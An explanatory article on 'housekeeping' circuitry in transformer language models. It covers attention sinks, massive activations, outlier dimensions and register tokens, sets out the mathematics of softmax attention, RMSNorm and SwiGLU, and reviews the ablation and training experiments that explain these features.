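# Housekeeping circuitry in transformers and its place in mechanistic explanations

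## What a transformer computes, and what is meant by housekeeping

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually of text, and builds up a vector of numbers for each item, layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies most large language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, try to identify which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

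Some of what researchers find inside transformers does not look like work on any task. Many attention heads (the units that move information between words) put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A few of the numbers computed in the middle layers are thousands of times larger than those around them and barely change from one text to the next. Housekeeping is a working label for parts like these. It means computation that regulates routing, scale or storage in much the same way across inputs, rather than producing content for a particular task. The term has no agreed boundary, and some of the usual candidates may fall outside it.

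### From tokens to predictions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many models also add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front. A learned table then maps each token to a vector, whose entries are called channels. The vectors had 512 channels in the original transformer and have several thousand in many current models.

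Every layer changes these vectors by addition. A layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each of them computes an update and adds it to what is already there. If $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell .$$

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands the recursion to show that the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. So a large number that an early block adds to the stream stays there until a later block subtracts it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, which gives a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

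Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each attention head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together give a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query. Language models allow only $j \le i$, so that no position has access to later text. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

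$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O .$$

The matrix $W_O$ carries the result back to the full width of the residual stream.

The denominator is the total of all the numerators, so the weights are positive and sum to one whatever the scores are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while scores of −10, −10 and −10 give a third each. Only the differences between scores affect the weights. Even when nothing in the text is relevant, a head must distribute a total weight of one, and its output is near zero only if the values receiving that weight are small or cancel out. A common explanation of attention sinks starts from this constraint. The first position can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always exactly one.

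The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the original design it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 ,$$

which widens the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and narrows it back. Each of the 2,048 intermediate entries is a neuron. It measures how well the input matches one pattern and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion. Llama, Meta's family of open models, uses a variant (SwiGLU) that multiplies two such projections together.

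The last piece is normalization, which rescales the vector before a block uses it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the version that Llama and many other models use, RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_{j} x_j^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of channels and $g_i$ is a learned gain for each. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The original transformer normalized after each addition, but modern models do it before each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). The stream itself can therefore grow without limit, and each block gets only a rescaled copy.

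RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square (RMS), so doubling the whole vector doesn't change the output, but making one entry very large shrinks all the others. For example, if a vector has 4,096 channels, each of magnitude 1, and all gains are 1, the RMS is 1 and the vector is unchanged. If one entry is then raised to 2,000, the RMS rises to about 31, the large entry becomes 64, and every other entry shrinks to about 0.03 in magnitude.

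*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that many studies assume LayerNorm has no significant role and ignore it. This is reasonable for a fixed input, because normalization is then close to a linear step with a single scale factor, and Barez and colleagues leave it out of their notation on those grounds. But the scale factor varies with the input, and a part of the network that works by changing the length of the vector has its effect through this factor, which the simplification holds constant.

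### Ablation, patching, attribution, circuits

Ablation replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given run) and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

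Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one saved from a run on another chosen input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) classes patching as a type of ablation, so the two terms overlap in the literature. To patch a component, a researcher might run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the component's activation, and substitute it during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. The method is precise because it cancels out everything the two prompts have in common, but this also means it misses any component that does the same thing on both.

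Attribution assigns each input token or component a share of the credit for an output. Some methods multiply a component's output by the vector for the predicted token, which gives the component's direct effect on that token's logit. Others use gradients to estimate what patching would show, which takes far less compute than patching itself. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores every connection in the network from two forward passes and one backward pass.

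A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. In a small two-layer model, for example, one head copies information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses that information to continue a repeated sequence. Researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour a circuit has to account for.

### Sinks, massive activations, outlier dimensions and registers

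The residual stream at one layer can be viewed as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each channel. A massive activation is one cell of the grid, an outlier dimension is a column, and a register token is an extra row. Attention sinks belong to a separate grid, which holds the weights that a head gives from each token to each other token.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions whatever its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, stresses that the token must also carry little information. Sinks are usually the first token, punctuation, or blank background in images. A sink head is a head that puts most of its attention on a sink for many inputs. The survey formally defines a sink as a token whose total received attention is more than a large multiple of the average,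 such as 1,000 times. That figure seems too strict for general use. Each position gives out a total weight of one, so the average total received is also one, and no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify.

A massive activation is an extreme value in a few channels at a few token positions, nearly constant across inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, require a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the layer's activations. In LLaMA2-7B they found a value of 2,622 against a median of 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values in that model qualified, all in the same two channels. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found that 20 of 24 recent open models meet essentially the same criterion, with a peak of about 700,000 in one Gemma 3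 model. The cutoffs are conventions. One of the four models that failed had a peak of 7,968 and missed only because the other values at that token were also large.

Outlier dimensions are channels that are unusually large across many tokens. Sun and colleagues identified them using a rule from Dettmers and colleagues (2022). A channel counts if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in over a quarter of the layers and for over 6% of the tokens, in at least 91 of 100 test sequences. They found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them was a channel with massive activations. This is good evidence that outlier dimensions and massive activations are distinct, at least in those models. Researchers often call outlier dimensions "outlier features", which is confusing because "feature" also means a direction that an interpretability tool has learned.

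Unlike the rest, register tokens are added on purpose by engineers. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that in large image models about 2% of patches (the squares of an image that serve as its tokens) had vectors roughly ten times the usual length, mostly in plain background areas. They interpreted this as the network overwriting these patches to use them as scratch space. So they gave it extra tokens with no content of their own, to be discarded at the end, and the oversized patches disappeared. The designers of DINOv3, a recent large image model, compared registers with other remedies and kept them, according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026). *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses two related terms that are easy to confuse with "register token": "register neuron"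 for the few channels whose large activations concentrate on the oversized tokens, and "test-time register" for a register-like token in a model that has not been retrained.

Sinks and massive activations often occur at the same tokens, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that they are distinct. The researchers could suppress either one without suppressing the other or making the model worse at predicting text.

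### A working test

A housekeeping part should contribute nearly the same thing on every input, harm many unrelated tasks when removed, and act on routing or scale instead of content. No single condition is enough. A fixed vector that some block always adds and no later block uses meets the first condition but is useless. The table of token vectors meets the second, since deleting it would ruin every task, but it supplies only content.

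Ablation can check whether a part's contribution is constant and how broadly its loss does harm. If the contribution is constant, replacing it with its average should change nothing. If many tasks depend on it, replacing it with zero should damage them all. Barez and colleagues help measure breadth with specificity, which is the effect of an intervention on one behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. A part that serves a single task scores near one, and a part whose loss hurts twenty tasks equally scores a twentieth. No comparable measure exists for the condition about routing and scale. Checking that condition requires an account of the mechanism, which leaves the most room for disagreement.

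Massive activations meet all of these criteria well. In their 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues set the few massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same values to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary values did no harm. The massive values also affect routing, since attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that hold them. Zeroing can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so the size of the collapse probably overstates the importance of these values.

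The evidence for other candidates is mixed. *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tested heads dominated by attention sinks. In most of the models, more than 4% of all heads could be zeroed without lowering average accuracy, and more than 14% could be zeroed while keeping it within 1%. These heads have attention patterns that look like housekeeping, but removing them does not cause the broad harm that the test requires, so they may just be idle.

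Storage is hard to classify for a different reason, since what the network stores may well be content. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patches. In telling types of aircraft apart, the classifiers reached 79.1% accuracy with an oversized patch and 17.1% with an ordinary one. The oversized patches hold information about the particular image, so they do not meet the constancy criterion. Sun and colleagues disagree about what registers are for. In their analysis, registers take values that do not depend on the image and work as fixed biases. If that is right, registers do meet the constancy criterion.

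The label "housekeeping" describes a component's function, which can vary with the input. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports a clear case in one- to three-layer transformers trained on a toy task, where the same head is an attention sink on some kinds of input and does ordinary work on others.

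## Why attention heads park their attention on one token

The term "attention sink" comes from work on an engineering problem. A language model generating text caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so it hardly mattered what the first tokens were.

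The damage varied by model. Losing the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90. But in Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer above the bottom two attended heavily to the first token, and the researchers traced the collapse to this pattern.

### Doing nothing under softmax

Take a head that can attend to 100 tokens. If all the scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 1%, and the head adds the average of 100 value vectors to the residual stream. Suppose that nothing in the text is useful at this position, so the best output would be zero. The weights must still sum to one, but one token can absorb nearly all of that total. If its score exceeds the other 99 by $s$, its weight is

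$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 99}.$$

With 100 tokens, a weight of 0.95 on one token requires $e^{s} = 19 \times 99 = 1{,}881$, or a score lead of about 7.5. The other tokens share the remaining 5%, so their joint contribution is a twentieth of the plain average. If the favoured token also has a value vector near zero, the head adds almost nothing. With 2,048 tokens, the lead must be about 10.6 to reduce the other tokens' contribution by the same factor.

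The same arithmetic explains the streaming failure. If the sink token drops out of the cache, the weights on the other tokens, which had totaled 5%, must now total 100%, so each grows twentyfold. A head that had added almost nothing to the output now adds a full-strength average of irrelevant tokens.

Sinks in real models often have small values, though some carry substantial information and are covered in a later section. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. To test whether the small value matters, they trained models of about 60 million parameters and counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to one token exceeded 30%. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. When they gave every head an extra learned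 key with its value fixed at zero, 73% of heads had a sink on that key, none had one on the first token, and the model predicted text equally well. When they fixed the extra value at a large vector instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. Training apparently places sinks on whichever target adds the least to the head's output.

### Active and dormant heads

These results fit the no-op account, which holds that when a head has nothing to add at a position, it puts its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, leaving the residual stream nearly unchanged.

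*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* isolates this behaviour in a toy task. Each sequence starts with a BOS token and continues with characters drawn according to how often one character follows another in Shakespeare. The exceptions are three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, each of which is followed by a copy of the character before it. In a transformer with one head and one feed-forward block, the feed-forward block learned to predict what follows ordinary characters, which depends only on the current character. The head learned to do the copying, attending to the preceding character at a trigger and to BOS everywhere else. Zeroing the head made the copying worse than a random guess and left the ordinary predictions unchanged.

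The paper calls a head active when it contributes substantially and dormant when it does not. It also identifies head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B as one that switches between the two on real text. The head attends to a variety of tokens on GitHub code, but almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing the head makes predictions much worse on code and hardly affects them on Wikipedia. This ablation is stronger evidence than an attention map alone because it shows that the head's output is dispensable when the sink is present.

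*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a first-layer head with a narrower trigger in Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise, the head attends to BOS. In the sentence examined, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

The number of heads that switch like this is harder to establish. Gu and colleagues compared 17 kinds of text and found that the share of heads with a sink barely changed. If many heads were dormant on prose and active on code, a similar number would have to do the reverse to keep that share level. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports many other heads that depend on context, but their triggers are harder to interpret.

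Training drives the pattern to extremes through a feedback loop. While BOS has a small value vector, shifting attention to it from other tokens removes noise from the prediction, so gradient descent raises BOS's attention score. Once most positions attend to BOS, its value vector gets added at almost every position, so gradient descent shrinks that vector. The smaller vector then favours still more attention to BOS. In a simplified version of the toy model, with the value held small and constant, the score grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ with training time $t$. It keeps growing, ever more slowly, long after the model has learned the task. OLMo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, follows a similar course. On a short test sentence, the first token and the full stops soon received over 90% of the attention in layer 24. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors shrank well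 below those of the other tokens.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues agree that a sink works as an approximate no-op. They argue that having many sinks helps a network by keeping it from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. In a stack of attention layers with no residual connections or nonlinear steps, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Real transformers have both, which slows the process, but great depth and long texts could still make the tokens too similar.

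To measure mixing, the researchers consider how much a small change in the starting vector of token $i$ can alter the final vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(1)} \bar a^{(2)} \cdots \bar a^{(L)} .$$

Each path is a route the change can take, one step per layer. Each $\bar a$ is the attention weight on one step, summed over heads, with an allowance for the residual connection, and $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Strong sinks lower the bound because weight that goes to BOS is not available for these routes, and BOS cannot pass the change on because it attends only to itself. The bound limits only the worst case, though, so the actual spread could be small even without sinks.

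Barbero and colleagues measured how far a change to one word spreads through Gemma 7B. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a short passage about Shakespeare and compared the vectors throughout the network before and after. The change spread much further when they ran the model without its BOS token. However, they tested only one prompt, and removing BOS may itself harm the model. The same researchers also trained 120-million-parameter models with BOS always in first place. Removing it at test time cut the share of sink heads from 91% to 0.05% but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma 7B depends on BOS to a similar degree, the experiment compares a working model with one that predicts text poorly.

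The bound also suggests that sinks should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues checked the first prediction on the Llama 3.1 family, counting heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the 8B model (32 layers), 73% in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78% in the 405B model (126 layers). But the models differ in more than depth, since the largest also has four times as many heads per layer as the smallest. Gu and colleagues, using a lower cutoff of 30%, compared sizes within five model families and found a clear increase only in Pythia.

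Barbero and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on text length. They trained 120-million-parameter models on five billion tokens each, varying the length of the training sequences from 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent in the models trained on 128-token sequences and much more common in those trained on longer ones, although the losses were comparable. All the models were tested on 64-token samples, so the difference comes from what they learned in training, not from the length of the test text.

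### Telling the accounts apart

The effect of text length has another possible explanation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues argue that sinks bias some heads towards short-range dependence, meaning links between nearby words that reflect the structure of a sentence. They name the mix of sequence lengths in training and the width of each head as the two main causes of sinks. Their argument is plausible because a head that needs only the last few words has more irrelevant tokens in its context as the text gets longer, and a sink can absorb the attention weight those tokens would otherwise receive. Barbero and colleagues' experiment on text length therefore supports this account about as well as it supports their own.

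Varying depth should distinguish the two explanations. Over-mixing builds up from layer to layer, so adding layers should produce more sinks even if the training texts stay the same length. A preference for nearby words gives no particular reason to expect this, but it does predict that sink heads mostly choose recent tokens when they attend to something else. The Llama 3.1 comparison can't distinguish the explanations because depth, width and the number of heads all increase together. A better experiment would vary only the number of layers.

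The no-op account predicts that a head's sink should weaken exactly where the head has work to do. The toy model, the code head and the apostrophe head all behave this way. The toy model has only one layer, so it also shows that a sink can form without over-mixing across layers. But the no-op account alone does not explain why models trained on 128-token sequences have almost no sinks. Their attention weights must also sum to one, and some of their heads presumably have nothing to do at some positions. Perhaps a little unwanted averaging does less harm in short sequences.

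These accounts are compatible because the no-op account describes what a head does at a given position, while the other two propose why a network benefits from heads that do this often. The evidence for the no-op account is better because it includes interventions on individual heads and on the value of the sink.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

The experiments so far don't show whether a softmax model could do the same work without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that it could not for one kind of task.

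Each sequence in the task begins with a BOS token that has no content. Every later token has random numbers as its content, and one of these tokens is also marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. At every other position it must output zero. The loss is the largest error at any position of any possible sequence, so a model with a low average error can still have a high loss.

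The main theorem concerns a single softmax head in a single layer. Choose any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Then there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random sequences,

$$a_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i .$$

In other words, a sufficiently accurate model puts nearly all its weight on BOS wherever it has to stay silent.

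The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an accurate model gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. The value matrix must then map that token almost to zero. Because the content is random, it must do the same to a whole range of tokens, including two that differ in just one content number. When each of these two tokens is placed directly before a trigger, the correct averages differ. But because both tokens' values are close to zero, the model's two outputs can differ only along one fixed direction, which the trigger token sets. The proof chooses a pair whose difference does not lie along that direction, so the model gets at least one of the averages wrong. Ordinary tokens therefore need informative values so that the model can compute the averages at triggers, and only BOS can take the weight without producing an output.

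This closes a gap in the earlier theory. The simplified model in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* does not strictly require a strong sink, because BOS can have a value vector that cancels the other tokens' contribution. The cancellation works only because the model assumes that the count of each character never varies, which keeps that contribution fixed. When the content is random, the contribution varies and a fixed vector cannot cancel it.

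Ran-Milo also shows that the task itself does not require a sink. ReLU attention replaces softmax with $\max(0, s)$, divided here by the number of tokens after BOS, so its weights need not sum to one. At the trigger, a head can score every token after BOS as 1 and output exactly the average. At other positions, it can score them all as 0 and output exactly zero, without attending to BOS in either case. As the theory predicts, in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens, softmax heads put nearly all their weight on BOS at non-trigger positions, while ReLU heads put almost none on it.

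Attention sinks in language models also depend on the sum-to-one rule. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between zero and one independently of the others. In a model with one billion parameters, the share of sink heads fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. In the small models, they then divided the sigmoid weights by their total so that they again summed to one, and sinks returned in 30% of heads, which shows that sinks do not require the exponential in softmax.

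The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. A second theorem covers stacks of attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward blocks, but it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. A layer in a language model has many heads, whose outputs add together. Two heads could solve the task without a sink at any non-trigger position by averaging the same tokens with opposite signs, so that they cancel out everywhere except at the trigger, where one of them attends to BOS instead. Training does not seem to favour solutions like this. All four heads formed sinks in Ran-Milo's model with two layers and two heads per layer, though in a larger model at least one head did not. The theorem also requires almost zero output at non-trigger positions, while a language model may tolerate some noise. How many heads in a real model face a task this strict is an empirical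 question.

### When sinks appear in training

A newly initialized model has no attention sinks. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, which trained for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They did not form when the models trained for the same number of steps on far less data. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, and narrow attention windows, which let each position attend only to the last few tokens, prevented them. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0 to 0.5 raised the share of sink heads from 15% to 41%. At a strength of 5, sinks vanished, but the model barely learned to predict text.

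Sun and colleagues found much the same in models with seven billion parameters. Of the five learning rates they tried, the one that gave the lowest perplexity also produced the most sinks. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the share of sink heads from 46% to 63%. Widening each head from 8 to 128 dimensions raised it from 4% to 46%, perhaps because a wider head can more easily separate the sink's key from the others. The researchers regard the share of sinks as a good indicator of healthy optimization, but good training doesn't require sinks, since the sigmoid models trained nearly as well with almost none.

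Xiao and colleagues proposed that the sink usually forms at the start of the text because every later position can attend to the first token, which makes it the easiest one to train for the role. Changing the training data can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink mostly shifted to the second position. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink formed there.

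Larger models differ widely in how quickly they develop sinks. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured the share of heads whose attention to the first token was at least 30 times a baseline, using ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. In Pythia 1B the share rose gradually, from 11% after 6 billion tokens to 58% after 300 billion. In OLMo 1B it jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. The rise was gradual again in OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks but was trained on data from the same source as OLMo's. So the type of text alone cannot determine the timing.

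In both OLMo and OLMoE, heads that continue repeated sequences (induction heads) formed long before sinks became widespread. OLMo had three induction heads after 23 billion tokens, but half its heads were sinks only by 264 billion. This order fits the feedback loop, in which a head needs a way to output almost nothing only after it has learned to produce useful output at other positions. In the toy task, too, attention to BOS began to rise as the head learned to copy. But Xu compares the appearance of a few induction heads with the point when half of all heads were sinks, so the comparison shows when sinks spread rather than when they first appeared. At its earliest checkpoint, OLMoE already had its induction heads, and a few percent of its heads were already sinks.

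Xu found no sink heads in the lowest two layers of any of these models at any checkpoint and calls this an architectural property. It does not hold for all transformers, because the apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues studied attends to BOS by default and is in the first layer of Gemma 7B. Xu also reports that a head which became a sink never stopped being one. All of these measurements used sequences of random tokens, so a head that is dormant on them could still be active on code.

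## How massive activations are made, kept and cancelled

The first token is usually a language model's strongest attention sink and the most common place for massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found them in channels 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so most texts contain four massive activations, and a text with neither contains two. In LLaMA2-13B they occur in channels 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at some words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

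The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of about 5.5% of those averages. In the 13B model, the standard deviations were about 1%. For an activation near the median, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

This is why setting the massive values to their averages leaves LLaMA2-7B's predictions almost unchanged, while setting the values to zero ruins the predictions. In the 13B model, perplexity on Wikipedia text stays at 4.88 with the averages but rises to 5,729 with zeros. Zeros also reduce its accuracy on the test questions to 37.5%, slightly below the 40% expected from guessing. The network relies on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues therefore compare them to bias terms, the constants that many neural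 networks add at each step regardless of the input. Unlike an ordinary bias, which is a stored parameter, a massive activation is a constant that the network computes afresh for every text.

### Added early, removed late

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by a different group, follows the values from block to block. The paper counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers make 64 blocks. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds the massive values to the residual stream. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, removes them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba with 72 blocks, block 14 adds them and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. The blocks in between add 100 to 1,000 times less to the channels that hold these values, so the values stay almost constant through most of the network.

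The massive values stay in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels them, which presumably happens because they would otherwise interfere with the final prediction. If they were still there after the last layer, RMSNorm would shrink an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.004, and the prediction at the first token would hardly depend on what that token was.

The cycle is much shorter in hybrid models, which replace most of their softmax attention with linear attention, a method that needs less computation because it compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations peak immediately before each softmax layer. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they followed one channel of the sink token. Layer 11 wrote a large value to it, later tokens attended heavily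 to the sink token in layer 12, and layer 12 then added a value of the opposite sign. They also trained small models with a single softmax layer placed early, in the middle or late, and the peak moved with the layer. This is good evidence that these activations serve softmax attention.

The spacing of the softmax layers determines how long the values last. The 1.3-billion-parameter models kept on average 7% to 27% of the peak value between softmax layers when one layer in twelve used softmax, and 78% to 93% when one in three did. The long plateau in an ordinary transformer, where every layer uses softmax, looks like the limit of this trend.

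### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A single block can produce such large values because the feed-forward block in Llama-style models multiplies two projections of its input. With $x$ as the normalized input vector, the SwiGLU block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. For large positive $z$ this function is close to $z$ itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that, at tokens with massive activations, the blocks that add and remove the values operate in this range, so SiLU drops out of the formula. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ki}$ an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$. The output in channel $k$ is then

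$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x ,$$

where $S_k$ is the symmetric part of $\sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so the output is also $\sum_j \lambda_j (s_j\cdot x)^2$. In the massive channels one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest. Keeping only that term gives

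$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta .$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm, with its gains folded into the weight matrices, gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of channels. The angle between $x$ and $s$ is $\theta$. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda$. A vector pointing exactly along $s$ gives $\lambda d$, which is 4,096 times as large in LLaMA2-7B.

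The large $\lambda$ comes from a few neurons whose gate and up rows are nearly parallel, so each neuron in effect squares a single projection of the input. $W_{\text{down}}$ also has unusually large entries from these neurons to the massive channels.

The paper also finds that the massive channels have almost the same direction $s$, which explains why they always become large together and in fixed proportions. If so, each massive value is the product of a factor for the channel and a factor for the token. The four values that Sun and colleagues published for LLaMA2-7B in 2024 fit this pattern. They were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the largest times the smallest should equal the product of the other two. The products are 1.25 million and 1.24 million, less than 1% apart.

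Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, dispute that massive channels share a direction. In a Llama-style model with 1.28 billion parameters, they found a typical cosine of 0.53 between the directions for massive channels, against 0.46 for ordinary ones. But they count a channel as massive if it ever exceeds five times the median at its token, a far looser rule than the usual factor of about 1,000. They also average over all layers, although a shared direction is needed only in the few blocks that add or remove the massive values. The two results could therefore both be right. Both groups agree that each massive channel has unusually high gain, concentrated in one direction.

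*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently traced the massive activations of Qwen3-4B to its seventh layer. The normalization before that layer's feed-forward block gives the first token a much longer vector than other tokens, because the first token's large entries are in channels with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. The derivation above folds the gains into the weights, so it counts the first step as part of the amplifier.

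Squaring is efficient, but massive activations can form without it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares seven-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with different feed-forward blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with an older design that has no gate. It was 688 when each block was replaced with a single matrix and 637 when the blocks were replaced with extra attention blocks. In those two cases the values built up over several layers.

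### Which tokens trigger the amplifier

The amplifier needs an input that points along $s$, and almost any token provides one if it comes first. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions.

The difference comes from attention. Because the first token attends only to itself, each head simply passes on its value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to a fixed matrix:

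$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_1) = \Big(\sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\, x_1 ,$$

with one term for each head $h$. The same matrix applies in every text, and it turns the first token's vector towards $s$. At later positions the token's own value vector has a smaller weight and mixes with those of other tokens, so the result varies with the text.

A fixed matrix can turn thousands of different vectors towards one direction only if they already share a component. The tokens whose vectors it doesn't turn that way are mostly rare characters, whose vectors remain close to their random starting values because training seldom updated them. This suggests that training may give all the more common tokens a shared component, which the matrix then amplifies.

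Full stops and line breaks also develop massive activations, but in a different way. Their starting vectors align closely with the gains of RMSNorm, so they are unusually long after normalization. In the early layers, many heads at these positions attend mainly to the token itself, so it is nearly as isolated as the first token, and the same fixed matrix acts on it. This explanation is incomplete for LLaMA2-7B, where only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, even though later ones start with the same vector.

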